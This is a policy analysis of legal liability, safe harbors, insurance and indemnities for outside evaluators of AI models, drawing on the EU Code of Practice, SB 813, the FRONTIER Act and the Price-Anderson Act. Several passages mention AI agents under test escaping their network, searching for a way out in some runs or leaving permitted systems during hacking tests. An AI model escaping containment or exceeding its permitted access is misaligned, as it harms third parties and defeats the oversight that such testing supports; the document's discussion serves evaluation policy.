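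In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from section 1201. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, thought that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms and that an exemption would not solve them. She called the research important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help. Her reasoning suggests that section 1201 was less of an obstacle than the researchers had feared.

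### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed published terms on retaliation against evaluators. Under Measure 3.5, general-purpose AI developers that sign the code must give enough independent evaluators free access to their released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than one already assessed as safe are exempt. Developers also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing what they find.

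An evaluator keeps this protection if it meets five conditions. It must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- intentionally use its access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use its findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

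The first three conditions depend on intent, so an evaluator that carelessly leaves a connection open would probably keep its protection. It is less clear what counts as retaliation. If a third party collects $100 million from the developer, the Code does not settle whether the developer would be retaliating by asking the evaluator to pay its share. The evaluator could call the request a legal consequence of its testing, and the developer could reply that it is only dividing the liability, as it would with any other partner.

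Measure 3.5 applies only once a model is on the market. Appendix 3.5 covers outside evaluations before release. It requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and security procedures, and to protect any confidential information they need. But it contains no promise against retaliation, so evaluators that want protection before release have to negotiate it. An unfavorable finding could also harm the developer most at that stage, because it could delay the launch.

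The Code is also a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was published with a statement from its lead drafters that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. An evaluator does not sign the Code, so if a developer breaks its promise, the evaluator may have to complain to the regulator rather than sue.

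### Invited evaluators and uninvited researchers

An invited evaluator can negotiate a contract before the test starts. The contract can authorize the access, which removes most of the risk of the developer bringing a CFAA claim, and can include a liability cap or an indemnity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses what such a contract should contain when evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR worked this way at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and later at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

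Charnock and colleagues suggest a clause in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should also cover court demands for the evaluator's records. The evaluator would warn the developer, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The contract could also preserve the evaluator's whistleblowing rights, so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose between breaking a confidentiality clause and staying silent about a danger.

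Working on site also changes who controls the hazards. If the developer runs the network, a court is less likely to blame the evaluator for an open connection. But evaluators may test the monitoring systems that the developer uses every day, which Charnock and colleagues warn could trigger false alarms or disrupt real work. The promise not to sue should therefore cover the developer's own losses from agreed tests.

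An uninvited researcher must accept the developer's standard terms, some of which require business users to indemnify the developer. But she normally tests a released model with its safeguards in place, on the developer's servers, so she is less likely to harm a third party. She also has more freedom to publish, whereas in the OpenAI investigation the developer could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. An invited evaluator can get better protection from the developer but often handles more dangerous models.

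*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbors for both groups. Developers could adopt them by contract immediately, and lawmakers could add to them by statute. To qualify, an evaluator would have to follow published rules for testing, disclose flaws responsibly, and avoid misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, the evaluator would have to show that it had met these conditions.

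The table shows what protection each text offers or proposes.

| Text | From the developer | From prosecutors | From outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' model promises | Yes, on conditions | No | Only a public statement of good faith |
| HackerOne's statement | Yes, for systems the company owns or controls | Only a promise not to report the researcher | Only a public statement of good faith |
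| Justice Department policy | No | Partly, for security research | No |
| EU Code, released models | Yes, on conditions | No | No |
| EU Code, tests before release | No | No | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Yes, on conditions | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Charnock and colleagues' contract clause | Yes, within the agreed scope | No | No |

### Why a developer's promise does not stop outsiders

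A developer can give up its own claims but not someone else's. In the hypothetical accident, the outsider could therefore sue the evaluator for $100 million even if the developer had signed every promise in the table.

The safe harbor could still matter after the outsider has been paid. Suppose a court finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the evaluator 40 percent, and the outsider collects the full $100 million from the developer. Normally the developer could claim $40 million in contribution from the evaluator and take its entire $15 million. If the safe harbor also covers contribution claims, the evaluator keeps the $15 million, as it would with a liability cap of zero. But if the outsider sues the evaluator first, the evaluator loses the $15 million despite the safe harbor.

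The evaluator therefore still needs an indemnity from the developer. Even with one, it would remain a defendant, and legal fees could use up its reserves long before a judgment. An indemnity is much more useful to a small organization if it covers legal costs as they arise.

A statute could go further and abolish the outsider's claim against the evaluator. Under joint and several liability, the outsider would still get $100 million from the developer. Under several liability, it would get only the developer's $60 million share, and its unpaid loss would rise from $25 million to $40 million, assuming the court still assigned 40 percent of the fault to the immune evaluator. If another law also protected the developer, the outsider could bear the whole loss. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap" and want safe harbors to avoid it.

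### What an evaluator can insure

An evaluator can buy several kinds of insurance, each covering part of the risk. Professional liability insurance covers claims that the evaluator did its work carelessly, such as a developer's claim that a mistaken rating delayed a release. Cyber insurance usually covers the cost of a breach in the evaluator's own systems, and often claims by people whose data it held, but it may not cover damage that the evaluator's agent does to someone else's network. General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property, but standard American wording does not treat electronic data as physical property, so it might not cover a wiped database.

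Ordinary exclusions can also leave an evaluator without coverage. Policies rarely cover intentional harm, and an insurer might argue that an evaluator that tells an agent to hack intended the result. The evaluator would answer that it meant the agent to attack only a simulated target. Many policies also exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to it in a contract. If an evaluator promises to indemnify a developer for the developer's own mistakes, the evaluator's insurer may refuse to pay.

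Insurers have recently added exclusions aimed at AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader one that also applies to professional liability. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Such an exclusion could remove almost all the cover for a company whose whole business is testing AI.

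Some insurers sell specialized AI policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, so that companies know what their existing policies cover and a market for specialized ones can grow. They think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A test of an unreleased hacking agent seems closer to the second kind, because insurers have few past accidents to base a premium on. Evaluators do not appear to publish their policies, so it is hard to know how many have useful cover.

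These details determine how much an evaluator's indemnity is worth. Suppose the evaluator's $15 million consists of a $10 million policy and $5 million of its own money, and its lawyers cost $3 million.

| What the policy covers | Left to pay the $100 million loss |
|---|---|
| The accident, with legal costs paid in addition | $15 million |
| The accident, with legal costs deducted from the $10 million | $12 million |
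| Nothing, because of an AI exclusion | $2 million |

In the last case, the indemnity covers 2 percent of the small loss or 0.1 percent of the large one, and the evaluator has to close. A developer that demands an indemnity from a small non-profit may therefore recover almost no money and lose an evaluator. The developer would usually do better to pay for a suitable policy itself, or to add the evaluator to its own insurance if its insurer agrees.

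### Does legal risk make evaluators more cautious?

No public survey seems to measure how often evaluators of unreleased models narrow a test or turn one down because of legal risk. The closest evidence comes from informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues had with other researchers. Some delayed their work or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others might choose milder attacks, or study text instead of images and tools, because they did not know how companies would react. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that Meta could close.

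These accounts are believable but do not show how common the problem is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out people who had been deterred completely, so it may understate the effect. On the other hand, they wanted a safe harbor and spoke to colleagues who may have shared their view. Much of the caution also came from fear of losing an account, which is less of a worry for an invited evaluator.

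Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their paper comes closer to a statement by evaluators, though not every author endorses every claim. They argue that an auditor with little money may rationally decline to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. For example, they say, an auditor may fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price has fallen after an honest but unfavorable report. Charnock and colleagues add that legal risk can lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

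In 2026, the legal risk did not drive the best-known evaluators away. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and four evaluators signed agreements with OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They may have received good legal protection or accepted the risk because the work mattered to them. It is also unclear from the signatures which tests they left out.

### Protection and care

The main objection to safe harbors is that evaluators who cannot be sued for accidents have less reason to spend money preventing them, and so may take less care. The breaches during Irregular's tests make this a serious worry, because a simple network check could have prevented them.

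However, the threat of a lawsuit is already a weak incentive for a small evaluator, which can lose only its $15 million whether the outsider's loss is $100 million or $2 billion. It may worry more about its reputation, since no developer wants to hire an evaluator that lets models escape. An insurer can also require precautions before selling it a policy. Protection from lawsuits would still weaken the incentive to prevent smaller accidents, whose damages the evaluator could afford to pay.

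Supporters of safe harbors reply that protection can depend on careful behavior. All the proposals have some conditions, but most were written with human testers in mind. Longpre and colleagues' rule that researchers test only permitted systems makes sense for a person who chooses what to attack. But an AI agent can leave the permitted systems without anyone deciding that it should, and the evaluator might then lose its protection despite taking every reasonable precaution. The EU Code has the opposite problem, because its conditions about intent may protect an evaluator that took no precautions.

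A better safe harbor would make protection depend on what the evaluator does before and during the test. It could require the steps that Anthropic now asks of its evaluators, such as network checks and live monitoring, and proof that the evaluator took them. An evaluator that skipped the network check would lose its protection, but one that took the required steps would keep it even if its agent escaped through an unknown software flaw. Small evaluators might need the developer to pay for the monitoring, but that would probably cost far less than an accident.

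## Bills that give developers legal protection in return for testing

Anyone harmed by a model can use the record of a joint test against its developer. Some lawmakers have therefore proposed giving developers legal protection if they submit to testing or disclose more about their models. Of the two main testing bills, one lost most of that protection before it became law, and the other protects auditors but not developers.

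### How a test becomes evidence

A test report can make a developer look careless and can also support a claim for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them for malice, among other grounds, and malice includes willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. That disregard is hard to prove without evidence of what the company knew.

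In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), that evidence came from the company's own crash tests. They had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, but Ford sold the car without fixing the problem. After a crash severely burned a 13-year-old boy, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld. The tests were good practice, but they hurt Ford in court because it had not acted on the results.

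Suppose that before the hypothetical accident, the institute had told the developer that its model searched for a way out of the network in 5 of 100 runs, and the developer did nothing. A jury could assign the developer more of the fault and add punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that when compensation is already substantial, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount. Damages could therefore rise from $100 million to $200 million, and California does not let companies insure against the punitive half.

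The outsider can get the report from the developer through discovery (the exchange of documents before a trial) or subpoena it from the evaluator. A confidentiality clause between the developer and the evaluator does not block a subpoena, though a judge may limit who sees the report.

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request a document that the government holds. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), it applies at least where the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. But the exemption covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. A developer's description of its model would qualify, while the institute's own measurements might not, unless they revealed what the developer had supplied. The institute could still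 withhold classified measurements. An exemption does not make a document privileged, so a court can still order the developer to produce its own copy.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A developer could refuse to hand over a memo in which its lawyer discusses a failed test, but its engineers would still have to answer questions about what the model did.

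A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Hiring the evaluator through a law firm may not be enough to qualify. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security company's report. Lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. Developers test models before every major release, so they would face the same objection.

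Sharing a privileged document with a government institute can also end the privilege. Most federal appeals courts reject "selective waiver", under which a company could show a document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Few courts recognize a privilege for a company's honest criticism of itself. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to apply that privilege to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reasons to carry out such reviews even without it.

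### Inquiries after disclosure

Disclosure can also lead officials to investigate. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Congressional committees generally do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, so a committee could press for documents that a court would let OpenAI withhold.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. The investigation is weaker evidence that disclosure invites scrutiny, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the FTC can still use what developers disclose. It can also demand documents before it sues anyone. It must normally keep those documents confidential, though a private plaintiff can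 ask the developer for them.

More inquiries are likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' oversight agenda will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### A test is also evidence of care

A developer that refuses to test could still be liable, because negligence covers dangers a company should have known about as well as those it did know about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with expert knowledge and test its products. A court that applied this reasoning to AI could find a developer at fault for a danger that an ordinary test would have revealed.

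Documented tests can help a developer defend itself in court. If a competent test found no problems, the developer can argue that it took reasonable care. If the test found a problem and the developer fixed it, the record may help even more, since it shows that the developer acted on the result. A developer that ignores a warning faces the greatest legal risk, and the law has good reason to hold that developer responsible.

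Developers still have reason to worry. A carmaker can move a dangerous fuel tank, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never attack the wrong target. An honest test report will usually list risks that remain after the developer has done what it can. A jury that reads the report after an accident may find those risks more obvious than they seemed at the time.

### California's SB 813

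California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The early version would have let private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations certify AI models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, developers of certified models would have had a legal presumption in their favor in civil suits. The presumption was apparently that they had taken reasonable care. An injured person already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption's value would have depended on how much evidence was needed to overcome it, and the certificate itself might have influenced a jury more.

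A later version, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, would have had a new state commission designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gave that job to an existing state agency.

The final text of SB 813 kept little of the legal protection. Under section 8898.4(b), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a company has had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Courts generally admit relevant evidence anyway. The clause does not change who must prove what, limit damages or keep the auditor's findings out of court. A developer can tell the jury that it had an audit, but the plaintiff can then cite what the auditor found.

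The law may not help with pre-deployment tests. It defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and its criteria for auditors concern their ability to assess systems "in operation". A hacking test of an unreleased model fits neither description well. The law also does not require developers to undergo audits, and it does not make them liable solely for missing one of its standards. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to write the requirements.

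Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Registration may make an auditor's work more credible in court, but this could help either side.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require assessments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July. It would apply most strictly to "very large" developers, which over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

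Each of these developers would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The developer would have 14 days to answer the IVO's recommendations. It would publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days of receiving it and keep the full version for at least five years.

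Section 5(q) of the bill bars anyone from suing a licensed IVO for losses connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules cannot be guilty of willful misconduct. The exception does not cover property damage, so a company whose servers were destroyed could not sue the IVO even for willful misconduct.

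Developers get no such immunity. Under section 9, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, which would include ordinary negligence law. The bill also does not stop an outsider from using an assessment report in court. Section 5(r) exempts these reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption affects only the parts the developer does not have to publish. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and the bill does not exempt them from their states' open-records laws.

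The bill would give IVOs a strong reason to write down every weakness they saw. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An outsider suing the developer could then use the IVO's records as evidence.

The immunity could also have an odd effect in the invented accident, protecting the evaluator from liability for a large loss but not a small one. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the evaluator is a licensed IVO that has assessed the model, the outsider can sue it over the small accident, because the loss is $100 million and the catastrophic risk has arguably not materialized. In the large accident, the loss is $2 billion and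 the evaluator is probably immune, even though it left the connection open. The bill's wording covers an IVO that lets a model escape, though the drafters may have been thinking of mistaken reports.

Two other provisions could affect this result. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The outsider could argue that a test designed by a government institute is such an activity, and that the evaluator therefore has no immunity. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of its work, and a specialist in hacking tests may well be a subcontractor. The subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its duties, but section 5(q) does not mention subcontractors. A court would have to decide whether the immunity covers them.

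By September, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Trahan has since started rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 she released a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but did not release the full text. It is therefore unclear whether the IVOs would keep their immunity. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

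### The RISE Act, Illinois and the White House Accord

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers more protection but in fewer situations. It covers errors that an AI product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil claims over these errors if it published technical documentation about the model, warned professionals of its known limitations and kept this information current. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct by the developer.

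The RISE Act would give developers legal protection in return for disclosure rather than outside testing. It would not apply to the invented accident, because the outsider is not a professional's client. The bill does not appear to have passed either house, and it too will lapse when this Congress ends.

Illinois's frontier AI safety law, SB 315, does not appear to offer developers immunity in return for testing. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. According to Trahan's later summary, Illinois could keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

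The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 gives developers no legal protection, since it has no legal force and cannot remove an outsider's right to sue. The six companies promised to hire external auditors, who will produce more records for plaintiffs to request. The FTC might also accuse a company of deceiving customers if it advertised its compliance and then did not comply.

### The exchange and its critics

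Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, set out the theory behind the exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers would gain more legal certainty in return for outside scrutiny that no law requires them to accept, which would benefit the public. Private bodies could also update their standards faster than legislatures can amend statutes or courts can develop rules case by case.

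This protection would not cover the hypothetical accident, in which no customer misuses the model. A broader version that covered testing would give developers a reason to accept tests that might otherwise create evidence against them.

One objection is that if developers choose and pay their auditors, the most lenient auditor may get the most business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. California's agency will have to consider whether an IVO's fee is independent of its findings. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for making verifiers accountable and letting the government revoke their licenses. Revocation is a serious threat, but under the bill's immunity an auditor would face few other penalties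 for causing a catastrophe.

Legal protection may make developers less careful, as it may evaluators. Suppose a $1 million monitoring system would remove a 5 percent chance of a $100 million accident. It would prevent $5 million in damage on average, so a developer that had to pay for accidents would buy it. An immune developer would have much less reason to, unless its certifier required the system. Certifiers would therefore have to think of every worthwhile precaution themselves, even though developers usually know more about their own models.

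The third objection is that victims could go unpaid. The table shows how much of the outsider's loss remains unpaid if each wrongdoer owes only its own share. It uses the earlier 60–40 split of fault between developer and evaluator and assumes the relevant law covers the test.

| Legal rule | Unpaid from $100 million | Unpaid from $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | $25 million | $785 million |
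| SB 813 in 2025, if the presumption defeats the claim against the developer | $85 million | $1.985 billion |
| SB 813 as signed | $25 million | $785 million |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | $25 million | $800 million |

The evaluator's immunity under the FRONTIER Act costs the outsider only $15 million, because the evaluator had no more than that to pay. Protecting the developer costs the outsider far more. If the state instead let the outsider collect the full loss from the developer, and the developer could pay it, the unpaid loss would be zero in every row except the second.

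Legal protection for developers is easier to defend when testing is voluntary, because developers can refuse to take part if they don't get it. The FRONTIER Act would make assessments compulsory for the largest developers, so Congress would not need to offer them immunity to get their consent. Tests by CAISI are still voluntary, and narrower protection might be enough for them.

### Protecting the disclosure instead

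The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about computer threats with the government or one another. Sharing is voluntary. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or descriptions of a security flaw, and "defensive measures" against threats.

A company that follows the act's rules when sharing such information, including a rule on removing irrelevant personal data, is immune from lawsuits over the sharing. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the other main terms. Sharing between companies is exempt from antitrust law, and information given to the government is exempt from federal and state open-records laws. Sharing does not waive privilege or trade secret protection, and federal agencies can use the information only for limited purposes, mainly cybersecurity.

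The act protects a company for sharing information, but not for the conduct that the information describes. If a company's carelessness let hackers steal its customers' data, telling the government about the attack does not cancel the customers' claims. A similar law for AI tests could let a developer give an institute its worst results without losing privilege or exposing the results to open-records requests. Under such a law, the outsider in the invented accident would keep its $100 million claim.

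The existing act would cover only some test findings. If a model found a flaw in widely used software during testing, a description of the flaw would probably qualify as a cyber threat indicator. A finding that the model ignores limits on its task probably would not, because it describes the model's behavior rather than a threat to a particular computer system.

Congress has gone further for transport accidents, barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though courts can still admit the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let the jury see the test logs but not an institute's opinion that a developer had been careless. This could make the outsider's case harder, since the outsider might need expensive experts to interpret the logs without the institute's explanation.

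It is hard to say how much the 2015 act has increased sharing. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that hacked American telecommunications networks. But Wiley is a law firm whose clients benefit from the protections. Comparing sharing before and during the act's recent lapses would provide better evidence.

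The act first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026 and restored it retroactively in February. In September, Congress extended it again through a stopgap funding bill, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns. Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which they said depends on the act's protections.

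Lawmakers have tried twice this year to renew the cyber sharing law for longer. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The House also included an extension through 2035 in its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations support that extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December 2026, the law was still due to expire on December 11, so a developer planning to share test findings in the new year could not be sure that the law's protections would still apply.

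## The Price-Anderson Act: insurance, pooling and a cap for nuclear accidents

The AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would protect some companies from lawsuits without setting aside money for the people those companies harm. When Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it also made sure that victims could collect up to that limit. The act has separate rules for commercial reactors and for contractors that do nuclear work for the government. Several researchers want a version of the act for AI.

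### Why companies wanted protection

Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, but few wanted to build one. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that the worst accident near a large city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. American insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1 percent of that damage. They had no accident record to base premiums on, and one accident could lead to claims on thousands of policies at once.

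Suppliers were just as worried, because a company that sold a valve for a few thousand dollars might face billions in claims if the valve failed. Reactor makers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, told Congress that they could not stay in the business without protection. Similarly, a small AI evaluator that tests a dangerous model for a modest fee could face claims far larger than that fee.

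U.S. Congress' *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) required the operator of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell. The government promised up to $500 million on top of that, and the act capped the combined liability of everyone involved at $560 million, so taxpayers backed almost 90 percent of the cover. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) began to replace their share with payments from the industry. Congress has renewed the Price-Anderson Act several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

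### Today's layers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, requires every site to have $500 million of liability insurance. A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers sells it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or roughly 0.2 percent of the coverage.

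If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million each. This payment is known as a retrospective premium because operators owe it only after an accident. Ninety-five reactors belong to the pool, including one that no longer operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the two layers:

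$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion

If that is not enough, each reactor's operator owes a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion, the cap on the industry's liability for the accident.

Victims of a very large accident might have to wait for their money. Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor in retrospective premiums, so collecting the full $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years. Before payments exceed 15 percent of the funds, a federal court must also approve a plan for whom to pay first.

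If losses exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more money. The act sets out a procedure for this but does not name a source of funds. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors argued that the cap was unconstitutional because it could leave them with unpaid losses. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary after such an accident, although victims cannot sue Congress for breaking that promise.

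Other countries put public money into the layers from the start. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly European states, provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. A layer funded by all the participating governments might suit AI tests that they run jointly.

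### Channeling and the waiver of defenses

The reactor operator's insurance and the industry pool cover anyone legally liable for an accident, such as a company that made a faulty valve. A victim can still sue that company, but the insurance and the pool pay the damages. Lawyers call this economic channeling. Many other countries use legal channeling, under which the victim can sue only the operator.

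Under the Price-Anderson Act, suppliers do not each need to buy nuclear insurance, and victims do not have to find out which of dozens of companies can pay. But a careless supplier bears none of the victims' losses. Because the act covers nuclear accidents, all ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude them. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI too, but no equivalent law provides the missing cover.

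Under the 1957 act, victims in many states still had to prove negligence. *Public Law 89-645* (U.S. Congress, 1966) removed that burden for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an accident that causes both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage beyond the site. After such an accident, the operator and everyone else under its coverage cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, nor can they rely on charitable or governmental immunity or most time limits. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries and how much they lost.

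This is close to strict liability, but it works through contracts. The government makes the waiver a condition of the insurance policies and indemnity agreements that operators need for their licenses. CAISI could not impose such a condition on a developer's insurer, because developers do not need a license or insurance to test a model.

### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, and insurance adjusters immediately gave evacuees money for living expenses. The adjusters asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and got back several thousand dollars. According to the NRC, the insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over economic losses.

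By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million available in the first layer at the time. No accident since has drawn on the industry pool either, so nobody knows how smoothly the operators of 95 reactors would pay for another operator's accident.

The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had escaped. Proving causation was a greater obstacle for about 2,000 people who blamed the accident for cancer and other illnesses. Courts rejected their claims because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received a large enough dose.

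The owner's losses were much larger than the claims. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, and Price-Anderson does not cover cleanup of the operator's own site. The NRC has since required operators to have separate insurance for this, currently at least $1.06 billion per site.

### The indemnity for Energy Department contractors

The rules for Energy Department contractors are the closest parallel to government-sponsored AI testing, since the government commissions hazardous work that a company or non-profit carries out. This arrangement is older than the act. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces it to the Manhattan Project.

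The department must indemnify these contractors against claims from nuclear accidents. The limit was $10 billion per accident in 2005 and has been $16.6 billion since 2023. There is no industry pool, and the department does not normally require private insurance, so taxpayers cover claims from the first dollar. The act allows the department to make this promise without an appropriation, which the Anti-Deficiency Act would otherwise forbid. For accidents abroad, Congress raised the limit from $500 million to $2 billion in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

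The indemnity also protects subcontractors and suppliers and, for accidents in the United States, anyone else who is legally liable. Contractors must copy the indemnity clause into subcontracts that involve a nuclear risk, a practice called flow-down. An AI evaluator could do the same to protect the cloud company that hosts its test.

The government indemnifies a contractor regardless of fault, even if the contractor was grossly negligent or caused the accident through willful misconduct. Under NIST's consortium agreement, by contrast, the participants indemnify the government.

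In the 1980s, members of Congress proposed making grossly negligent contractors repay the government. Critics feared that good contractors would then refuse the work, and in 1988 Congress chose penalties instead. The Department of Energy can fine a contractor for each day it violates a nuclear safety rule, even if no one is hurt. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal charges. A non-profit's fines cannot exceed the management fees it receives under the contract.

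The department can also reduce a contractor's fee. Workers at Los Alamos packed a drum of nuclear waste with the wrong absorbent, and in 2014 it burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. The department cut the laboratory operator's fee for that year by about 90 percent, or $57 million. It later waived the civil penalties because the operator had already lost so much.

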